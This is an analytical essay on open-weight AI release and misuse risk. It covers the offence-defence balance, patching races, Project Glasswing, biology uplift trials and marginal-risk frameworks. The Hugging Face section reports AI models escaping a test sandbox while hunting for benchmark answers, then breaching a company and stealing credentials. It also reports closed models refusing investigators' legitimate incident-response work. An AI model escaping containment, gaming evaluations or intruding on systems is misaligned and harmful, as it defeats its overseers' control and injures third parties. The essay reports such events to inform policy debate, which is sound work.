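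Theft would remove that advantage completely, and a thief would have no reputation or customers to lose. Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and say that some of the necessary improvements, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years. They note that intruders have already got into Microsoft's email systems. A thief might still keep the weights private to preserve an advantage over others, whereas a developer who publishes weights gives them to everyone. Closed developers also have a reason to filter training data, because a stolen model would still lack the knowledge they had left out.

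## Whether defenders with AI can hold off attackers with AI

If developers can't stop people from stripping the safeguards out of open models, supporters of openness need another answer to misuse. Yann LeCun argues that people who want to prevent attacks will have AI too, and that they outnumber the attackers and have more money, computers and talent.

### Good AI against bad AI

In January 2024 TIME asked LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, what would happen if AI helped attackers more than defenders. He said society could keep the technology secret and hope that the bad guys never got it, or open it up as widely as possible, so that progress was fast and they would "always trail behind". He favoured opening it up. "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI," he said, comparing the good systems to police and armies.

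The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that Americans can buy a gun almost anywhere, and that guns were a much bigger danger to them than AI. This doesn't explain how the good side wins. A better reply would have been that police prevail even in a country full of guns because they outnumber and outgun most criminals.

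His other remarks suggest he had something like this in mind. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that people are fundamentally good, and that many who fear AI fear it because they don't believe this. A few months earlier, according to Business Insider, he had said that criminals or terrorists would need 2,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI) hidden where nobody could detect them, along with plenty of money and talent. That sounds plausible for training a large model, but running a downloaded one takes far less, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs only one GPU.

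Hardly anyone disputes that most people are decent, or that decent people control most of the world's money, but this protects people only under conditions that LeCun didn't spell out. Defenders need models about as good as the attackers' models, and they have to put them to use in time. Defending also can't be so much harder than attacking that extra people make no difference, as when a poison has no antidote and more chemists couldn't save the victim.

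Open release helps defenders get comparable models, because everyone can download the same file. But it also removes the lead that LeCun wants the good side to have. He told TIME that "smarter, good AIs" would take down the bad ones. If the smartest model is open, attackers can download it on the same day as defenders, who then have to win through numbers, computing power and faster work. The good side may well have a lead of some months if the smartest model is closed, but that lead comes from the closed developers.

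### What the offence-defence balance is

Scholars of war and security call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) define a function, F(A, D), that gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. One of their measures divides the defender's spending by the minimum an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. If a company spends $1 million on defence and a gang needs $3 million to break in, the result is one third. If the gang needs only $100,000, the result is ten.

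The balance between attackers and defenders can shift even if both sides increase their spending equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. The attacker heads for any gap, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful as half a wall. They think it plausible that France would have done notably better against the German invasion in the Second World War if both countries had had twice the resources. Cost seems to have been one reason why France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border.

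Flaws in software can work in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and AI gives an attacker and a defender the same chance, p, of finding each one. The attacker can use only the flaws that he has found and the defender has missed. If the two search independently, the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × p × (1 − p). That is 9 when p is 10 per cent, 25 at 50 per cent, 9 again at 90 per cent, and about one at 99 per cent. In this example, better tools for both sides help the attacker until p reaches 50 per cent, and help the defender after that.

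Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. In War on the Rocks, they write that the defender will eventually find every flaw and leave nothing to exploit. Their work is the best academic support for LeCun's argument, since it implies that defenders could win in the end even if attackers had equally good AI.

It doesn't show how long the bad period would last, though, and it assumes that the defender keeps looking for flaws and fixes them. It also treats the program as finished, but Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that new features, new staff and even bug fixes can create new openings for attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence.

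Other people take comfort from history, since a graph of death rates in conflict shows no obvious long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, accepts that the graph hints at some kind of stability but argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offense and defense. That seems right. Nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945, largely because governments fear retaliation. Someone who releases a virus anonymously may not fear retaliation.

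*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "offense-defense balance", including the incentive to attack, the amount of damage and the difficulty of an attack. It questions the value of asking which side is ahead, since the aim in either case is to push the balance further towards defence. By the same reasoning, releasing a model's weights could be a mistake in a field where defenders are winning, if it helps attackers more, or sensible in a field where defenders are losing, if it helps defenders more.

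### The race to patch

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix is installed on the affected machines. An example with invented figures shows how defenders can remain exposed even when they use AI well.

Suppose a company publishes a fix, and its customers install it fast enough to halve the number of unprotected machines every 10 days. An attacker compares the fixed program with the old one to see what changed, and takes 2 days to build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. By then, the share of machines still exposed is 0.5^(2/10), or about 87 per cent.

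Now suppose that AI helps the customers halve the number of unprotected machines every day. The share exposed after 2 days falls to 0.5^2, or 25 per cent. If AI also lets the attacker build the exploit in 2 hours, the share still exposed by then is 0.5^(2/24), or about 94 per cent. The customers are then slightly worse off than they were at the start, even though they are patching ten times as fast.

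The result depends only on the ratio between the two times, so it doesn't change if AI makes both sides ten times faster. To get back to 25 per cent against a 2-hour exploit, customers would have to halve the number of exposed machines every hour, which would be very hard for a hospital or a factory that tests each update before installing it. Defenders do better if they can fix bugs before the software is released. Murphy and Stone describe how Google did this with SQLite, a widely used database program, after using AI to find a bug in it.

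Google is what Murphy and Stone call a leading-edge organisation, one that spends heavily on security and can adopt new methods quickly. Most companies are not like this. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of the country's businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

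Murphy and Stone call these companies "trailing-edge" and think many have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI reduces the effort needed for each additional attack, so a small company that wasn't worth a week of a skilled criminal's time may soon be worth a few minutes of computing. Companies also tend to increase their security budgets only after a breach.

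This weakens LeCun's point about numbers. The decent majority don't defend themselves collectively, because each organisation has to protect its own systems and an attacker can pick the weakest. A small firm does benefit when Apple secures the phones it uses or Google secures the servers it rents. But the firm still has to protect whatever it built or set up itself, and an excellent free model won't do that unless someone there has the time and skill to use it.

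### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful new model, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. This way of helping defenders, called Project Glasswing, is almost the opposite of open release. According to Techzine, about 50 partners took part, including the internet company Cloudflare, the security company Palo Alto Networks and large financial institutions. Within a month they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

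Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Techzine quotes an explanation that the bottleneck was "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches". Anthropic explains that people who find a flaw normally wait 90 days before publishing it, or around 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update. That delay works less well if attackers have a model that can find the flaw in the meantime.

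Some outsiders think the project has achieved much less than the early numbers suggested. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 software projects on Anthropic's public list. The list had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made VulnCheck doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4 per cent of its findings were genuine. The 202 can't be compared directly with the 10,000, because Anthropic lists only what it has disclosed, and it says independent human review limits how fast it can disclose more.

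Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the selected companies got less of a head start than Anthropic implied. But turning a flaw into a working attack is a different skill. Willison quotes results from a test called ExploitGym, in which Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, while most other models managed fewer than 15. So for a time, defenders with ordinary models may have been able to find many of the flaws that only a few models could exploit. That would favor defenders, but only until open models catch up at building exploits.

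A head start only gives defenders time, so a company that needs a year to install its fixes loses most of the benefit if comparable open models arrive after four months. Anthropic also chose Glasswing's partners. Its scans of thousands of open-source projects should help many organisations outside the group, but a company with its own old software and no invitation had to secure that software by itself.

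### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face had the opposite experience with closed AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack carried out by an autonomous AI system using a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run the attacker's code, then collected passwords and similar credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

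Hugging Face first noticed the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions using leading models from commercial services. This required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

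On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from one of its own model evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a restricted test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software while looking for the answers to ExploitGym. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but an attacker that can try thousands of routes with little effort needs only a few to work. The closed models that had refused much of the investigators' work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Anthropic had been giving other defenders special access to Mythos since April.

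Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called open source the fastest way to give every defender the necessary capabilities, "not just the biggest companies" (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks went further, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Nvidia made the incident part of its case for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The signatories of the open letter that Microsoft published that month also argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

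Delangue and Nvidia both profit from open models, but the incident supports their argument. During a real attack, the defenders used an open model, without needing anyone's permission, to do a job that closed models had refused.

The incident supports less than Sacks claimed, though. GLM-5.2 helped investigators understand the break-in and limit the damage, but it didn't keep the attacker out. Hugging Face also has specialist staff and the machines to run a large model, which most trailing-edge companies lack. Closed developers could reduce the refusals by checking who security teams are and lifting some safeguards for them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and test, before an attack, a model that they can run themselves. This seems sensible whatever the closed developers do, because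 a team in an emergency may not have time to prove its identity and may not want to send stolen passwords to another company.

Access to AI models matters for cyber defence, but the ability to fix the flaws the models find matters at least as much. LeCun's argument looks fairly strong for a company like Google, which can check its software before release and install fixes quickly. It looks weak for companies that take weeks to install an update, and security will probably get worse for them before they benefit from any long-run advantage for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the overall question open, partly because attackers may be able to use the same flaw-finding tools as defenders.

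### Attacks on people's trust

Software is unusually easy to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Security researchers often publish flaws after warning the software's maker, and this tends to work because the maker can usually release a patch within weeks. AI researchers used the same arguments in 2019 when they debated whether to release text-generating models. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the arguments may not carry over, because people can use AI to attack habits and institutions that nobody can update over the internet.

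In their example, criminals committed fraud by using AI to imitate the voice of a company's chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's ability to recognise one another by voice, which no company would want to remove from its staff. Software might detect the fake, but somebody would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with genuine calls that the software flagged by mistake. Criminals can also test their fakes against the detector. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that once their detector had removed the articles it could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

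The same paper contains a partial reply. On large online platforms, the defenders are often companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and are likely to discover a new trick before criminals do. A bank can also call customers back on a known number before it moves their money. So LeCun may be partly right about fraud. Good AI can reduce the losses, but people will have to put up with new checks and some suspicion, and attackers will keep adapting. These harms are serious but survivable, and society can learn from the early cases.

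### Biology

Dario Amodei thinks LeCun's argument fails in biology. In his July statement on Anthropic's website, he wrote that a capable enough model might help people to weaponise pandemic-level viruses quickly with widely available materials. He thought defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He presented this as a worry and didn't claim to have shown it.

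Suppose that an attacker infects 100 people and that the number of infections doubles every week. After 20 weeks, about 105 million people would have been infected. A vaccine that took only five months to design, test and manufacture would arrive after most of the damage. By contrast, a company that patches its software late does not make its neighbours' machines twice as vulnerable every week.

Better AI may not help defenders as much as LeCun expects, either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV still had no vaccine. They add that knowledge useful for attack may be useless for defence. For example, knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge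 doesn't help someone build a bunker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study which suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Covid-19 vaccines came faster than Amodei's "multi-year" suggests, since American regulators authorised the first in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The phrase is more accurate if he means the whole process, because making and giving billions of doses took much longer. AI could shorten the design stage further, but scientists designed the first Covid vaccines within weeks. Trials, manufacturing and vaccination took most of the time, and a better model speeds those up much less.

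Other defences work without a vaccine. If masks, cleaner indoor air and isolation lengthened the doubling time in the example from one week to four, the outbreak would reach 3,200 people after 20 weeks instead of 105 million. Governments can buy masks and air filters before anyone knows which virus to expect, and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA might stop the attacker at the start. These are probably the best answers to Amodei, but they require governments to spend money in advance, and they depend little on how many people can download a model.

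LeCun mostly replies that the threat isn't real. He told TIME in January 2024 that a RAND study had found current systems no help to people seeking recipes for bioweapons, because the systems only repeated what was already on the internet. He added that "future systems are a different story", and for those he relied on the good guys staying ahead.

In biology, though, the defenders who make vaccines and track outbreaks are mostly drug companies, universities and public health agencies. There are few enough of them that a developer could check who they are and give them a powerful closed model, much as Anthropic did with its Glasswing partners. Some researchers, especially in poorer countries, would probably miss out. But the argument that everyone needs the model to defend themselves has very little force in biology, because ordinary people can't make vaccines at home, however good the model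 is. It has some force in hacking, where everyone with a computer is a target and must do some of the defending.

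## How much danger open models add

Even if nobody can recall an open model, a particular release may add very little danger, because an attacker could perhaps get the same help from a search engine or a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. They think governments should consider further intervention only once researchers have shown that this risk is large enough to worry about.

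This puts them between the two camps, though somewhat closer to the supporters of openness. Their 25 authors include university researchers and people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. But people who want to restrict open models can use the same test, since it shows what they would have to prove.

### Six steps for two threats

Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone assessing a threat to work through six steps:

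1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Targeted phishing, where a criminal writes to a particular victim, is a fairly easy case. The threat is that a person with little skill could plan a campaign and have a model write the emails. But criminals ran such campaigns long before language models existed, and writing an email was never expensive. The main defences are the filters in email services and operating systems.

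To find a marginal risk at the fourth step, a researcher would have to show that emails written with an open model get past those filters, or fool people, more often than emails written by hand or with a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues found no such comparison in Hazell's 2023 study of AI phishing. For the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave, a closed model is a weak barrier here, and defenders can use AI too. The conclusion that open models add little risk depends on the assumption that the work of writing emails wasn't what held criminals back. That assumption was safer in 2024 than it is now, because a model on a criminal's own machine could research thousands of victims and answer their replies, with no company to close the account. Phishing may well get worse as a result, but it would still be a problem that banks and email companies already deal with.

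For biological weapons, the threat is an untrained person who obtains or makes a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The existing risk is hard to estimate because so few people have tried. Defences include the scarcity of laboratory skill, controls on materials, screening of DNA orders and any immunity people have from earlier outbreaks.

At the fourth step, a researcher has to compare what an attacker could do with an open model, with a closed one and with only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, by RAND and OpenAI researchers, which found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information an attacker needs. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. New defences are slower and harder to build than a phishing filter. A 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues warned that open models could give many people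 access to pandemic pathogens, and proposed legal liability and insurance. Kapoor and colleagues saw no evidence in the paper that these measures would stop a well-resourced attacker.

The sixth step matters most in biology. Two people can agree on the threat, the defences and the 2024 studies but reach opposite conclusions because one expects models to stay about as helpful as they were and the other expects them to improve quickly. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal risk would be higher if someone could fine-tune a model on biological data to help cause a new kind of pandemic.

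They applied the framework to seven studies, each of a different misuse, and found all but the one on child sexual abuse material incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't by itself show an increase in risk.

Applying the framework, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models do add considerable risk in the case of faked sexual images. People made such images with Photoshop for years, but someone can now fine-tune an open model to produce pictures of a particular woman and share the model with people who have no skill. Some of these models run on a phone. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse.

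However, the 2024 paper rated the added risk as low for finding flaws in software. ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 had both spotted the same flaw in a piece of code, and security staff already had automated tools for the job. The rating assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Because the paper stated its assumptions, readers in 2026 can see which of them now look doubtful.

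Kapoor and colleagues also admit that assessing marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. The framework doesn't compare the added danger with the benefits of release, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### The NTIA's advice to keep watching

President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024. According to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor models and to act as they became more capable.

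The NTIA was judging the models of 2024, and much has changed since. President Trump revoked Biden's order, but the government still tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's work on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 looks much like the monitoring the NTIA had in mind. But Z.ai released the model's weights for download on 16 June 2026, three weeks before CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. Testing after release can inform decisions about later models, but it can't inform the decision to release the model being tested.

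The closed models used for comparison have changed too. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on high-risk biology requests and scored them on how often they refused appropriately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, scored 96.4 per cent, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6 per cent. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4, also closed, scored only 28.1 per cent, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.1 per cent.

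When closed models answered most dangerous questions, an open model that did the same added little danger. The strongest closed models now refuse nearly all such questions, so an equally capable open model that answers them adds more, even if it is no more dangerous than before. But many closed models still refuse less than half the time, so a person refused by one may be able to get an answer from another.

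*Beyond the Binary* argues against waiting for clear evidence of harm. It says the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, and that without tests in advance, people may discover only after a model's release that it is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, asking them for evidence of danger, while *Beyond the Binary* puts it on developers, who would have to show that a powerful model is safe enough to publish. Neither side has much evidence, so for the most capable models, the choice of who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome.

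### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some worked with language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet.

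Of the people with language models, 5.2 per cent (4 of 77) completed the core sequence, against 6.6 per cent (5 of 76) of those without. One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. The trial gives no sign that the models turned novices into competent virologists, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, if the models had really doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

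The results on individual tasks were more favourable to the models. Hong and colleagues pooled them and estimated that the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have somewhat lowered a novice's chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial measured how much language models help people who already have the internet. If that benefit is small, publishing the weights of a comparable model can't add much either. That was a good argument for releasing a model as capable as those of mid-2025, but it is much weaker for a model released a year later, especially if developers have corrected the wrong advice that models often gave novices in 2025.

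Computer-based tests suggest that models have become very good at the parts of the work that don't have to be done by hand. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave models and human experts three tasks: designing fragments of DNA, getting an order past DNA screening, and programming a laboratory robot. The experts spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks, and their average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. Every model did better than the median expert. The experts made mistakes in both biology and programming, so those with expertise in only one of these fields may have been at a disadvantage.

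This does not show that a novice with a 2026 model could make a virus. The mid-2025 models also did well on written biology tests, and the novices who used them still mostly failed at laboratory work. But the robot task is a reason for some concern, because a novice's lack of skill matters less as machines do more of the laboratory work. As of November 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models is publicly known, so people who claim that these models do, or don't, make novices dangerous are extrapolating from computer tests or from a small trial of older models.

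### Testing the worst version of a model

A developer that wants to know an open model's marginal risk has to test what other people could turn it into, because nobody else is required to test the altered copies before people use them, as Toh and Jain point out.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI tested altered copies of gpt-oss before its release. For biology, the team rewarded the model for success at tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

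The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with existing open models, it might have slightly increased the biological abilities available to the public, but in most of the biology tests at least one of those models came close to it without any special training. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

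This is about as close as any developer has come to carrying out the fourth step for its own model. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, now consider this kind of worst-case testing necessary before releasing the most capable open models. They also think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't restrict who uses it once it is released.

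The main weakness is that the OpenAI team could find only the capabilities it managed to draw out in 2025. An attacker with the same weights can use later training methods, better software for running agents, or a second model. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to the training, the tools or the way it releases a model. This is sensible for a developer's next version, but the developer can't recall weights it has already released, whatever new tests show. OpenAI also chose the tests, ran them and set the threshold for a product it wanted to release. The company deserves credit for publishing its method, which lets outsiders try to get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

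### What GLM-5.2 did not refuse

By the summer of 2026 the best open models were far more capable than gpt-oss. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI safety, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks, and it refused none of them. CAISI's conclusion on biology was milder. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than American models did.

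A model's lack of refusals makes little difference to a determined attacker, who could have cheaply removed any refusals. It matters more for people who wouldn't take that trouble, and for companies that build products on the model without adding their own protections. The lack of refusals also helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack.

How much GLM-5.2 added to the danger depends more on what it can do. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it was released, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how a copy running on the company's own machines solved three short but difficult tasks that required chaining several steps together and changing approach when the first one failed.

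Another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, did less well in a joint test by the American and British institutes in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 41 tasks Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off. The article suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, which is also Ng's view. Criminals don't get closed models with the safeguards off, so the gap between the open and closed models they can use is probably smaller than the test results show. Still, Kimi K3 adds no danger on those tasks if it never succeeds at them.

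The reassurance lasted only until 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai thought the model so capable that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access first. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman had a reason to exaggerate the danger, since OpenAI sells a competing product, but Z.ai had no such reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing its own model.

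### The baseline that creeps upward

The most serious criticism of marginal risk is that the baseline changes as new open models are released. If every developer compares its new model with the open models already available, each release can look harmless while the total danger keeps growing. Tse and colleagues accept this point, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also makes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each new open model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by 10 per cent over the previous one, and that everyone considers this increase too small to worry about. The chance would be about 2.6 times its starting level after 10 releases (1.1^10) and about 6.7 times after 20, even though no single model added more than 10 per cent.

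OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because existing open models came close to it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, rates a new model's effect as "Limited" for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. It compares the model with 12 open ones, including gpt-oss and GLM-5.3. Z.ai had held GLM-5.3 back in August because of its hacking skills, but within three months it was part of the baseline for judging another model. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so the least cautious developer raises the baseline for all the others.

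Defenders of the comparison can reply that nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, so keeping Beam private protects hardly anyone if Beam is no more dangerous. This is a good argument for one developer deciding whether to release one model, but a poor one for a legislator. A legislator's rule would also apply to the next 20 releases, and could prevent an increase in danger that no single developer causes.

A better reply is to use a baseline that doesn't move. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this, saying that researchers can compare a model with baselines other than the present situation, including hypothetical ones. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 defined its "High" level for biology by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so other companies' models could not lower the standard. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically check whether the cumulative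 trend calls for a stricter threshold. They add that whether a capability is acceptable can depend on how good a society's defences are. For example, if governments had made DNA screening universal in the meantime, a novice with a better model might be no more dangerous than before.

A fixed baseline removes the creep, but it requires someone to measure how much the newest models help people compared with having no AI at all. For laboratory work, the closest measurement is the trial by Hong and colleagues. It ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had replaced the models it tested by the time its results appeared in 2026. A larger trial with current models would probably face the same delay, unless researchers could start it while a model was still private and its developer was willing to wait for the result before releasing it.

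## How far the case rests on doubt about near-term capabilities

People who defend open models answer the worry about misuse in two ways. The conditional version of their case is that today's models can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, so developers may as well publish them. This argument holds only while models stay that weak. The unconditional version is that even a dangerous model does less harm in everyone's hands than in the hands of a few companies or governments.

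The conditional version of the case requires the expected harm from misuse of a published model to be small at the level of capability models have reached now. The unconditional version requires that, at every level of capability, misuse would do less expected harm than leaving the model with a few owners, counting the benefits everyone else would miss. A trial in which novices fail at laboratory work is evidence about misuse at one level of capability, but provides little evidence about higher levels. A good account of what an AI monopoly would do to democracy shows that the harm from concentrated ownership is large, but not that it is larger than the harm from misuse.

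Someone can reasonably hold both versions, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, so switching between them doesn't answer an objection to either.

The conditional version of the case holds that release is safe only below some level of capability, so somebody has to test models to find out whether they have reached it. Its supporters rarely mention this requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that regulators should look only at applications.

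### What LeCun, Ng and others claim

In September 2024 VentureBeat reported LeCun's complaint that many supporters of SB 1047 had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed this on inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and overestimating their employers' lead. The complaint is about the speed of progress, so it belongs to the conditional version of the case and would no longer hold if the next steps turned out to be easy.

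LeCun's keynote at the United Nations in June 2026 contains both versions of the argument within a few sentences. In the transcript published in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he says that the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapon recipes are "very widely overstated". He then says that restricting access would be "extremely dangerous for democracy", and compares it to limiting the printing press in the 15th century. The comparison is unconditional, since printers did spread harmful books and hardly anyone now thinks the authorities should have stopped them. But it is persuasive partly because no book could break into a company's network, so the unconditional version still relies to some extent on doubt about AI's capabilities.

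LeCun also explained his doubts to the UN. He said language models are "not very smart" but are very good at storing knowledge and repeating it at the right time. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where models can "invent new things a little bit". In those fields the reasoning is closely tied to the language it is written in, and a computer can check automatically whether a new program or theorem is correct. He expected human-level intelligence to take much longer than two or three years.

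The exception matters because hacking is largely coding. An exploit is a program, and an attacker can test it by running it. So LeCun's account gives a reason to expect models to become good at hacking, even if they stay poor at nearly everything else.

LeCun's reasoning is stronger in biology, where nobody can check a new pathogen automatically, and it supports doubt that a language model will invent one. But the disturbed loner whom Amodei worries about needs known information at the right moment rather than an invention, and supplying it is roughly what LeCun says these models do well. The small trial with mid-2025 models didn't settle whether that help would make up for his clumsiness in a laboratory.

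LeCun's doubt covers only language models. He told the UN that "another revolution" would produce systems able to deal with the real world, and that his new company is based on this hypothesis. The company gives him a commercial interest in the limits of language models, much as Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in their power. The case for publishing the systems that succeed language models can't rest on those limits. He seemed to accept this in 2024, when he told TIME that future systems were "a different story".

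Ng mixes the two versions in a similar way. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Ng (2024), in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, wrote that people were using the term "AI safety" for speculative risks with "little basis in science", a point he credited to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. He praised the governor for asking for an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. That argument is conditional, since such an analysis could come out against him. In the same letter he called it a fundamental mistake to regulate technology instead of applications. That objection would apply however capable the models became, so it conflicts with letting the evidence decide.

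Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI and defends open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. He reasoned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the same capability threshold, and that he saw little public evidence of new harm more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. He called his opponents' warnings a falsifiable prediction.

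After a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period, and said his view was closer to the idea that open models are "providing balance" between attack and defence. Unlike the claim that little harm will follow, this could be true even if a lot of harm followed.

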